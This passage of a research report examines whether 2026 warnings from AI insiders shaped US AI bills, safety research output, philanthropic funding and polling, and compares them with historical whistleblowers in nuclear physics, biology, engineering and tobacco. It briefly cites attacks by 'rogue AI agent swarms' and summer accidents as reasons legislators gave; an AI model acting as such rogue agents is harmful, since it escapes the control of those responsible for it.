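- **Content.** Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, opposed a light touch and did not want a weak federal standard to override state laws.
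- **Time.** Members of the House were leaving for six weeks to campaign for the midterm elections on 3 November.
- **Republican leaders.** Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said companies could regulate themselves and that a halt would help China. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

Cruz also reportedly blocked a separate bill to create an AI Safety Board. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September.

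Trump preferred a voluntary accord, which he and the heads of AI companies signed that autumn. In early December a White House body called the SI Force (for "superintelligence") gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). California's legislators had dropped compulsory audits from SB 53 fifteen months earlier. But the accord is not backed by statute, and a president can abandon it as easily as Google abandoned its weapons pledge.

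The reasons that sponsors gave for acting are on record, and they mention the summer's accidents at least as often as the warnings.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Reason given | Plan older than Coxon's post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Great American AI Act, draft | Mythos's hacking abilities (Trahan) | Yes |
| 15 September | Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal ask for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI | Attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" | Yes |
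| 16 September | Dozens of groups ask the Senate for binding standards | AI incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" | Partly |
| 19 November | SAFE AI Act, outline | Incidents (Jacobs); incidents and experts' warnings (Beyer) | Not publicly |
| 3 December | MONITOR Act | In a September essay, warnings and rogue agents (Schiff) | Not publicly |

Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, credits the warnings with reviving existing bills. His evidence is mainly that sponsors began promoting the bills in the week after Coxon's post. The only letter he quotes, from Hawley and Blumenthal, cites the rogue agents but no insider. Sponsors have a motive to cite accidents, which are harder to dispute than a resigning researcher's opinion, so their letters may understate the influence of insiders.

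When legislators mentioned warnings, they rarely separated people who had given something up from people who were still building AI. Schiff (2026) cited "AI experts and industry executives" together in his 13 September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, and was glad that the biggest companies wanted regulation. This record does not support the prediction that officials would give more weight to warnings from people who had given something up.

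Schiff's essay contains one documented trace of an insider's idea. He called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. Just the day before, Amodei had proposed outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Schiff did not name him, and others had made similar proposals, but the timing makes Amodei the most likely source. Schiff also wrote that Californian companies and workers had been telling him about an existential threat for years. That slower influence cannot be traced to a dated document.

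The bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which Politico published in October, was less ambitious than Amodei's essays. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic may have been aiming for a bill that a Republican Congress would pass. But anyone weighing an executive's warning should look first at the rules the executive's company asks for.

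### Three bills in December

The elections gave Democrats control of Congress from January 2027. Within a month of the vote, three bills were competing, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared them. All three bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
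|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Binding safety standards | A licence before release | No binding federal standards |
| Limits on the pace of progress | Yes | No | No |
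| Stage | Discussion draft | Introduced on 3 December | Revised text |

In July the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) listed audits, model cards and incident reports, but no power to block a model. By December the bill included that power, no longer overrode stronger state laws, and had lost its Republican co-author, Obernolte. He had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept federal override of state laws, so his absence is enough to explain why the override disappeared.

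The power to block is harder to explain, because Hashim gives no reason for it and the accidents, the warnings and the election all came between the two versions. In September, the campaign group ARI (2026) had published a coalition letter calling for binding standards and for states to keep their own laws. Trahan's revision let states keep their own laws but did not set binding standards.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what insiders have demanded. It would allow the American centre that replaced the AI Safety Institute to set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to require human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. No earlier bill had directly addressed the pace of development. The source could be the employees' July statement, Amodei's first essay or Kokotajlo's testimony to senators. Beyer said the sponsors were consulting experts and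 safety leaders but named none. Insiders therefore probably influenced the bill, but it is unclear which ones.

### What each kind of demand achieved

Insiders have asked governments for whistleblower protection, company disclosure and the power to block a model. Disclosure has gone furthest, with laws enacted in California, New York and the EU, though Congress has only drafts. Companies had to change little to comply, because many already published safety frameworks. Anthropic praised California's SB 53 partly because it matched what the company already did voluntarily, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. Lawmakers dropped more demanding requirements, such as independent audits.

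Protecting people who speak out seems to demand even less of companies, yet they fought hard over the scope of that protection. OpenAI had given up almost nothing by dropping its non-disparagement terms, but a law that let any contractor report any safety risk would have exposed every company to disclosures it could not control. The prediction that companies give way on what they can easily abandon therefore holds only if lost secrecy counts as part of what they give up. Insiders' allies have not made such protection their priority either, and the September coalition placed it among "other important measures", below binding standards and independent testing.

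The power to block a model has advanced least in the United States. Newsom vetoed a bill that forbade risky releases, and SB 53 did not revive the ban. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission order a dangerous model off the market, but the EU agreed that law before most of the recent warnings. Hashim thinks MONITOR's licences would write into law the approvals the Trump administration already demands. By December 2026, members of both parties in Congress had proposed legislation with a power to block models, which no warning from 2023 or 2024 had brought about. The accidents of summer 2026 are the most obvious difference between the two periods.

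All three bills will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. If the new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in its first month, the Commerce Secretary could halt a dangerous model almost at once, but most of the other rules would not apply until the summer of 2028.

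## Counting papers, money and opinion

Drafts of a bill can show an insider's influence only if somebody kept them. Papers, grants and opinion polls appear every year, so the figures can show whether research, funding or public opinion changed when insiders spoke out, though they are much less useful for showing why.

### Papers about AI safety

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. A language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers that the conferences accepted between 2019 and mid-2026 and picked out 2,328 on AI safety. The share of accepted papers on AI safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026.

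Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted safety papers at ten conferences and found that their share rose in almost the same pattern, from 0.5% in 2020 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. The two counts are not fully independent, because the ten conferences include the same three and both counts relied on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But Silva also re-sorted samples with a model from another family, which agreed about 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper.

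Whether the jump appears depends on the definition of safety. Both counts use a narrow one, centred on aligning, interpreting or securing very capable systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used keywords to find papers on "responsible AI", which also covers privacy, fairness and transparency. The number of such papers rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025, but their share at the large general conferences has stayed around 8%. Within the category, papers on security and safety rose from 276 in 2023 to 521 in 2024.

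The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University, uses a still broader definition and looks far beyond conferences. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* puts safety at about 2% of all AI research for 2018–2023, the same share as in the previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*. The evidence therefore points to a sharp turn towards one kind of safety research after 2023, but not to a general turn towards studying AI's harms.

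Few of the new papers directly address the dangers that insiders described. In Silva's count, 72% of safety papers are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or alignment training. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers deal mainly with control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Conference counts understate the amount of this work because much of it appears in company reports, preprints and blog posts.

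### Testing for a break

An interrupted time series is the standard test of whether an event changed something that people measure repeatedly. The analyst fits a trend to the years before the event, extends it beyond the event as an estimate of what would have happened anyway, and compares it with the real figures. For a share that grows by a percentage each year, the equation is

log(share) = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − T)

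Here t is the year, T is the first year that the event could affect, and D is 0 before T and 1 from then on. The rate of growth before T is b, the jump at T is c, and the change in the rate of growth from then on is d.

To test the effect of the warnings of spring 2023, when Hinton left Google and the extinction statement appeared, T should be 2024. Researchers submit papers six or seven months before a conference, so almost all the papers presented in 2023 were finished or nearly finished before Hinton resigned.

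| Year | Safety papers at the three conferences | Share of all papers | Share on the 2019–2023 trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Before 2024 the share grew by about 40% a year. In 2024 it was twice the trend, or roughly 190 papers more than expected, and it then grew by about 42% a year. In the equation, c is large and d is close to zero. The trend rests on only five points, but leaving out 2019 or using a straight line lowers the expected share for 2024, so the jump is real. The estimate of d is less certain, because a straight-line trend would make growth after 2024 look much faster than before.

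A sudden event would produce a single jump on top of steady growth. But ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement all came between the 2023 papers and the 2024 papers, so the test can estimate only their combined effect. Monthly data would hardly help, because a study started in December 2022 in response to ChatGPT and one started in June 2023 in response to Hinton could have reached the same conference.

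Analysts often deal with overlapping events by adding a comparison series that the other events should have affected equally. AI ethics is the obvious candidate, and Silva found that its share stayed between 5% and 7% of papers from 2020 to 2025. That steady share would point to another cause for the jump in safety papers, such as the warnings, only if ChatGPT had raised interest in both fields equally. ChatGPT did more for safety research, because red-teaming and interpretability need capable language models to work on, and researchers had many of them from 2023.

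Other evidence also weakens the case that the warnings caused the growth in safety research. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found that AI subjects in general grow in sudden jumps, most of them without a famous scientist raising an alarm. Most of the growth in safety research also came from outside the organisations that the AI safety community had built. Safety organisations or funders that the study tracked were involved in five of the nine safety papers of 2019, but only 150 of 954 in 2026. Insiders could still have reached ordinary researchers through the news, but testing that would require asking the people who switched subjects in 2023 why they did.

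### Grants, budgets and company spending

*AI safety funder bulletin* lists the main private donors, with best guesses from public information of how much they give. These amounts add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, though some money is counted twice because funders give through one another.

| Money | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | $400 million, then $1 billion expected | 2025, 2026 |
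| Ten smaller funders together | About $150 million, then $800 million expected | 2025, 2026 |
| British taskforce that became the AI Security Institute | £100 million | Announced in 2023 |
| American AI Safety Institute | Up to $10 million | 2024 |
| LawZero, from Canada and Germany | Up to 300 million Canadian dollars | Promised in 2026 |
| Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft, total planned spending | $650 billion | 2026 |

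The $650 billion figure comes from Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Donors' expected giving in 2026 is about 0.3% of that. The ratio shows the difference in scale but does not measure neglect, because most of the $650 billion pays for buildings and chips, while grants mostly pay for people.

Private giving has risen steeply since the warnings of 2023. Longterm Wiki quotes an overview that put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety that year at about $46 million. By these figures, the organisation gave nearly nine times as much in 2025. The two estimates may count different grants, but that could hardly explain the whole difference.

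The rise in funding is harder to credit to insiders. Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, was already funding research on AI risk in 2015, when it added to Musk's grants. Hinton and Bengio cannot have started its interest, though they may have made it easier to give more. The AI boom has also enlarged the fortunes behind the grants. The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing for AI safety in 2025 and may give $250 million in 2026. Coxon's post cannot explain the expected rise for 2026, because the bulletin's forecasts date from before August.

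There are also very few donors. The eleven organisations employ about 110 people on AI safety grants, 70 of them at Coefficient Giving. In the acknowledgements of conference papers, researchers thanked Open Philanthropy 120 times and the next most-thanked private funder ten times. An insider who convinced a handful of people could therefore affect this budget more than one who convinced millions, and that effect would not show up in a poll.

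Companies' own spending on safety is the hardest part to compare, because training a model to refuse harmful requests is both safety work and product work. Published research gives a rough indication. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI (systems that produce text or images) from leading companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Safety and reliability accounted for 255 of the companies' 1,272 papers (20%) and 438 of the universities' 3,140 (14%). The companies' true share is probably lower, because they have more reason to withhold research on making models more capable.

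### What AI researchers believe

AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term future of AI, has repeatedly asked people who publish at leading conferences how likely it is that the long-run effect of advanced AI will be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The median answer was 5% in 2016, in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023, when 2,778 people answered. It did not change, although insiders' warnings might be expected to influence their own colleagues first.

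ChatGPT, the pause letter and Hinton's departure all came between the last two survey rounds. In 2022 researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and in 2023 the date was 2047. Their estimate of the probability of disaster did not change. Overlapping events therefore matter less here than in the count of papers, because there is no change to attribute to any of them. The warnings could have affected the estimate only if something else cancelled their effect.

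The median is a blunt measure, since people tend to answer with round numbers like 5% or 10%. The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In 2022 one group of respondents gave a median of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI. The 10% that Nolan cited came from another group, even though its question was narrower and covered only cases caused by people's failure to control AI. Only 17% of the people AI Impacts approached in 2022 responded, and 15% in 2023, so the figures may over-represent those who find the subject interesting. They are still good evidence against the idea that the famous warnings of 2023 converted the field.

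### What the public thinks

Local American officials did become more supportive of AI regulation over the same months. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* found that 56% of local elected officials wanted the government to regulate AI in spring 2022, and 74% did in May and June 2023. Support among Republicans rose from 43% to 68%. The second survey round began within weeks of Hinton's departure but also six months after ChatGPT's release, and two rounds cannot show when opinion moved between them.

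Since 18 April 2024, the sociologist Jason Jones has asked 11 Americans a day how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", on a scale from −3 to +3. Jones found little change in the first report, in 2024. In *Support for AI Development* (2026), Jones reported that average support had fallen by about half, from 0.99 over the first 30 days to 0.46 over the 30 days to 31 May 2026, but remained positive. The respondents come from a website that pays people to answer surveys, so they are less representative than a good national sample.

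Jones also searched for the date when the trend changed. Support seems to have risen by 0.41 points a year until 18 April 2025 and then fallen by 0.98 points a year. The standard error of that date is 19 days, so the turn could have come at any time from about mid-March to late May. Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027* appeared in early April, but so did President Trump's tariffs, which shook the stock market, and his party had taken power in January. An interrupted time series requires the analyst to name the event first, because an analyst who starts from the break will always find a possible cause.

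The respondents' own explanations suggest more ordinary concerns. Jones found that the odds of their mentioning water or electricity rose more than sixfold each year. This gives some support to Lichtenberg's view that opposition to data centres had soured the public on AI before Coxon resigned.

A single poll taken after an event cannot show that the event changed opinion, which makes the polls of September 2026 easy to misread. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) presented one as coming "in the wake of warnings from industry figures", and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Some of the alarm was already there in late May and early June, when a poll reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that 27%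 of voters thought extinction from AI likely, although only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues.

Repeated questions are more useful. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a result from February, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) gives one from an AP-NORC poll of 24–28 September. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with September 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) and Bloomberg's article give results from two rounds, both before Coxon's post.

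| Question | Earlier reading | Later reading | Same wording? | Coxon's post in between? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is moving too fast | 63%, February 2026 (Pew) | 64%, September 2026 (AP-NORC) | No | Yes |
| Liberals concerned that AI will end humanity | 42%, 2023 (YouGov) | 61%, September 2026 (YouGov) | Yes | Probably |
| Conservatives concerned that AI will end humanity | 45%, 2023 (YouGov) | 44%, September 2026 (YouGov) | Yes | Probably |
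| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56%, April 2025 (Quinnipiac) | 70%, March 2026 (Quinnipiac) | Yes | No |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44%, April 2025 (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 (Quinnipiac) | Yes | No |

The largest changes in Quinnipiac's polls came before Coxon's resignation post. YouGov (2026) had also found 71% saying that AI was moving too fast in May, four months before the post. The Pew and AP-NORC figures don't show that opinion stayed the same afterwards, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Leaving out the unsure would raise Pew's 63% to 75%, so the difference between the two polls could be anything from a small rise to a large fall.

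The clearest result is that the parties have moved apart. In 2023 liberals and conservatives were about equally worried that AI would end humanity, and since then nearly all the increase has been among liberals. In Jones's series, Republicans have supported AI development more than Democrats since December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. If warnings alone had caused the change, conservatives should have moved too, since they heard many of the same ones. People may be judging the warnings by which party is in power, or liberals may have heard more of them.

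Two existing series could give a better answer on Coxon. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) covers the same core questions in February–March and June–July 2026, so a third round would allow a comparison with identical wording. In June 2026, Jones extended the existing trend to predict that average support would be +0.01 in December. A figure well below that would suggest that opinion had soured faster than before, but it would not identify the cause, because the attack on Hugging Face also came after the forecast. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) noted in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that company leaders were calling for a slowdown too, and that data centres had become a prominent issue in the midterm elections.

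## Insider warnings in other sciences and industries

The rise in AI safety papers and the swing in opinion polls are only a few years old, too recent to show whether an insider's warning can have a lasting effect. Physicists, biologists, reactor engineers, a software expert and a tobacco executive warned about their own fields between 1945 and 1996, long enough ago to see whether the effects lasted.

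### The atomic scientists

On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists working on the American bomb at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory finished a secret report for the government. James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, chaired the group, which included Leo Szilard. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could not keep the United States safe because foreign physicists knew the basic facts. Buying up uranium would fail because the Soviet Union probably had its own, and a bigger stockpile of bombs might tempt an outgunned enemy to strike first. The remaining option was an international agreement, and dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would destroy the trust it needed. The report proposed demonstrating the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island.

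The Franck Report also addressed readers who thought an international agreement on nuclear weapons was hopeless. It argued that the arms race would begin in earnest once the United States revealed the bomb, so the country should wait and build up its lead. It estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

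The government's scientific advisers, who included Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, disagreed. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they concluded that no technical test would convince Japan to surrender. Officials could therefore choose between two groups of insiders. The groups differed over how Japan's leaders would react, and knowing how to build a bomb did little to help them predict that reaction. Franck's group could not appeal to the public, because publishing the report would have been a crime.

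After the war the scientists could speak more openly. In October 1945 President Truman urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which would have allowed military officers to run a new atomic energy commission. The House committee at first held only one day of hearings. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos went to Washington and formed a federation with a small office and one secretary. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large trade union federation backed them. Truman withdrew his support, and a Senate committee advised by the physicist Edward Condon wrote a bill giving control to five civilian commissioners. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

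The protest succeeded even though scientists were divided. According to Atomic Archive, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence found the May-Johnson bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. The drafts are fairly good evidence of the protesters' influence, because the new bill contained what they had asked for. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, on the website The President and the Bomb, describes the first version as representing the Manhattan Project scientists' views. But White House staff had also criticised the May-Johnson bill, and Truman might have dropped it under less pressure.

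Congress then amended the new bill in ways the scientists disliked. After news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, senators turned a section on spreading information into one on controlling it. The final Act made a broad class of atomic information secret from the moment anyone produced it, so the museum's account is too generous in crediting the Act with relaxing restrictions on scientific knowledge.

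During this campaign, in January 1946, Eugene Rabinowitch asked the army to declassify the Franck Report, which he had drafted. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, shows that the censors cut political sentences with no technical content. One expressed the fear that other nations would come to regard America as a "nascent Germany", though Wellerstein is not certain of the word "nascent". The censored text appeared in May 1946, too late to affect the use of the bomb, but it showed that the scientists had foreseen the political problem before Hiroshima.

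The Atomic Energy Commission closed in 1975, after Congress decided to separate the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. Civilians still run the agency that makes American nuclear weapons. International control, which Franck's group had cared about most, never happened. Wang, in *American Science in an Age of Anxiety*, traces how scientists eventually adapted to the Cold War state. In 1948 a House committee attacked Condon as a security risk.

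Some scientists kept working on arms control. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, helped found the Pugwash conferences in 1957, where Western and Soviet scientists could talk privately. These contacts contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Treaties on arsenals have been less durable, and the last one limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

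### The biologists who paused

In July 1974 eleven biologists asked their colleagues to stop two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). The first gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The second joined DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Laboratories grew these molecules in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might spread. The biologists admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to appoint a committee and write rules, and called for an international meeting.

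Paul Berg had already postponed some of his own experiments, and two other signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had invented the method that others were rushing to use. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everybody observed the pause.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reconstructs the meeting from tapes and interviews. David Baltimore opened it by warning the participants that if they could not agree, they had nobody else to turn to. On the third evening lawyers described how an injured laboratory worker might sue, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up making the rules. The organisers wrote a statement overnight. The next morning Berg called for a show of hands, over Cohen's protest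 that he had not seen the final wording. Four or five people voted against, including Cohen and James Watson, both signatories of the 1974 letter. The following day the new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules.

The full guidelines of 1976 matched each type of experiment to precautions. They set four levels of protection for laboratories, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers on leaving, and three levels of safety for the bacteria. At the middle level, only about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold the money from anyone who broke the rules.

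Scientists often cite Asilomar as a model of responsibility, but revisionists see a profession protecting its right to govern itself. The historian Susan Wright has argued that the organisers reduced a broad social question to one of laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. Fredrickson supplies some evidence for this view. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg worried aloud that the recommendations might end up "crystallizing into legislation", and the meeting never formally discussed a letter from the activist group Science for the People asking for the public to have a part in the decision.

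The scientists' later lobbying is stronger evidence. In 1977 New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it after biologists led by Norton Zinder campaigned against it, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return to Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). Zinder, who had signed the 1974 letter, wanted a pause that scientists controlled and opposed a law that others would enforce.

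It is harder to show that Asilomar prevented federal legislation. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission like the one for atomic energy. His bill died in a House committee, partly, in Xconomy's account, because two chairmen disliked each other. By late 1977 experiments had also reduced fears about the laboratory strain of *E. coli*. And the biologists' own warning had helped create the demand for laws, since the hearings, bills and lawsuits came after Asilomar. *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), Katja Grace's case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes only that the meeting "plausibly averted regulation". *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) is more favourable and takes the first guidelines as proof that scientists can regulate themselves.

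Both sides tend to overlook local rules on recombinant DNA. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, adopted an ordinance in 1977 and later extended it to companies, although the National Library of Medicine states that no proposed federal, state or local law passed. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. The NIH guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, so the lack of a federal statute mattered most for the industry these scientists were founding.

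The dangers turned out to be effectively nonexistent, according to MIRI. NIH relaxed the rules substantially from the end of 1978, and in the late 1980s the committee began reviewing experiments that put genes into people. In 2019 NIH replaced it with a committee on emerging technologies. The new committee cost about $440,000 a year, and its charter expired every two years unless the government renewed it, according to NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)*. In May 2025 its members learned by email that it was closing, according to a news story republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. It met for the last time that September.

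The guidelines remained in force after the committee ended, and NIH still required its grant recipients to follow them in August 2026, when it published a draft policy to replace them. NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) shows that the new policy would cover research on biohazards in general and that the public could comment until 19 October.

### Three reactor engineers and a missile shield

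On 2 February 1976 Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, managers in General Electric's nuclear division in California, resigned together. They told a congressional committee that month that accumulated defects in design, construction and operation made a nuclear accident certain, with only its time and place unknown. They wanted the country to give up nuclear power and campaigned for Proposition 15, a California ballot measure that would have severely restricted it. Voters rejected the measure by about two to one in June.

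Bridenbaugh also had a narrower complaint about the Mark I, a compact containment that General Electric sold as the last barrier against a radioactive release. He had managed a review of the design. By his later account, he thought some plants should shut down while engineers finished the analysis, and the company and its customers refused. A regulator could have acted on this complaint, but the press mostly reported the larger claim. Opponents used the same tactic McCarthy had used on Weizenbaum, pointing to the engineers' ties to Creative Initiative, a spiritual movement that supported the measure.

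The engineers testified without the best document on the Mark I, which was still in the government's files. In 1972 Stephen Hanauer, a safety official at the Atomic Energy Commission, had suggested discouraging containments of this type. His colleague Joseph Hendrie found the idea attractive but replied that reversing the policy could end nuclear power. The exchange did not become public until later in the 1970s.

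Days before the vote on Proposition 15, California's governor signed a law that barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. The law still applied in 2025, when legislators proposed exempting small reactors. The engineers' resignations may have helped the law pass, but the legislature had started its hearings the previous autumn, and the law dealt with waste, not accidents.

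Another company designed the reactor that partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and a presidential commission blamed the accident mainly on the operators' training and the regulator. In 2011, three reactors with Mark I containments melted down at Fukushima in Japan after a tsunami cut their power. The following year, U.S. regulators ordered stronger vents on American Mark I plants. The order came 36 years after the resignations, and Fukushima is enough to explain it.

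David Parnas objected to something that did not yet exist. In 1985 the Pentagon appointed Parnas, a leading expert on software design, to a panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. The work paid $1,000 a day. Parnas had long advised the navy and did not object to military research, but he resigned within weeks. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) he argued that nobody could ever trust the software:

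1. An engineer can test a bridge at a few loads and infer the rest, because small changes in load have small effects. In software, a single wrong character can change everything, so a few successful tests prove little.
2. Large programs become reliable only after people use them and correct the faults. The first real use of this one would be a nuclear attack, lasting perhaps half an hour, with no time for repairs.
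3. The program would need to recognise enemy missiles and decoys whose behaviour its writers could not know, and which the enemy could change.

The rest of the panel disagreed. That December, they reported that the software was feasible if the designers built a loose network in which each part could keep working when others failed. They also expected that even an imperfect shield would complicate an attacker's plans. Parnas answered that a system built in separate parts still had to work the first time. The underlying dispute was over the aim, since Reagan had promised to make nuclear weapons obsolete and an imperfect shield could not do that.

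Parnas got more support outside the panel. He and Weizenbaum argued against two of its members in a public debate at MIT, and thousands of academics pledged to refuse money from the programme. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found a significant probability that the software would fail catastrophically in its first battle. Congress kept funding the work at a reduced rate and had spent about $30 billion by 1993, when the government turned to defence against shorter-range missiles. The collapse of the Soviet Union explains that change better than Parnas's criticism does. In 2025 President Trump ordered a new national missile shield, including interceptors in space.

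### The tobacco documents

Jeffrey Wigand was head of research at Brown & Williamson, then the third-largest American cigarette company, until it dismissed him in 1993. In November 1995 he testified under oath that the company had known nicotine was addictive and had used ammonia compounds to increase its effect. He risked jail by testifying, because a Kentucky judge had ordered him to keep silent. The company sued him, and its investigators compiled a 500-page file on his past. The Wall Street Journal checked the file and found little support for many of its accusations.

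Merrell Williams exposed Brown & Williamson before Wigand did. As a clerk at a law firm that worked for the company, he secretly copied about 4,000 pages of its papers, which reached Congress, reporters and the University of California in 1994. In a 1963 memo, the company's chief lawyer had written, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." The university put the papers online in July 1995, after the company failed to stop it in court. Few people remember Williams, although the documents he copied were public months before Wigand testified. Wigand could explain the chemistry and say who had known about it, and no company could dismiss him as an outsider.

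Wigand's testimony mattered because a lawsuit was already under way. Mississippi had sued the cigarette companies in May 1994 to recover what it spent treating poor smokers, and other states followed. Earlier suits by smokers had usually failed because juries thought the smokers had chosen to smoke, an argument that didn't apply to a state. The courts could also order the companies to hand over files, and the companies eventually produced millions of pages.

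In November 1998 the largest tobacco companies agreed with 46 states to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop some forms of advertising and close three industry bodies that had promoted doubt about the dangers of smoking. Four other states had already settled. The companies gained protection from further suits by the states. The states spent most of the money on things other than preventing smoking.

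Federal regulation took longer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never granted it. Congress granted that authority in 2009, in a law that forbids the agency from banning cigarettes. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the law, which opponents nicknamed the Marlboro Monopoly Act. Although industry fees pay for the FDA's tobacco centre, the government removed the centre's director and laid off many of its staff in April 2025.

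### Conditions for lasting change

The two campaigns of the atomic scientists had different outcomes, so they count as separate cases here.

| Case | Narrow request | Who decided | Documents | Organised colleagues | Event that bore the warning out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report, 1945 | Yes: demonstrate the bomb first | The president, advised by officials running the project | No | No: leading scientists disagreed | None before the decision | None |
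| Civilian control, 1945–46 | Yes: replace one bill | Congress | The bill itself | Yes, with outside allies | Hiroshima had shown the stakes | Commission until 1975; civilian control continues |
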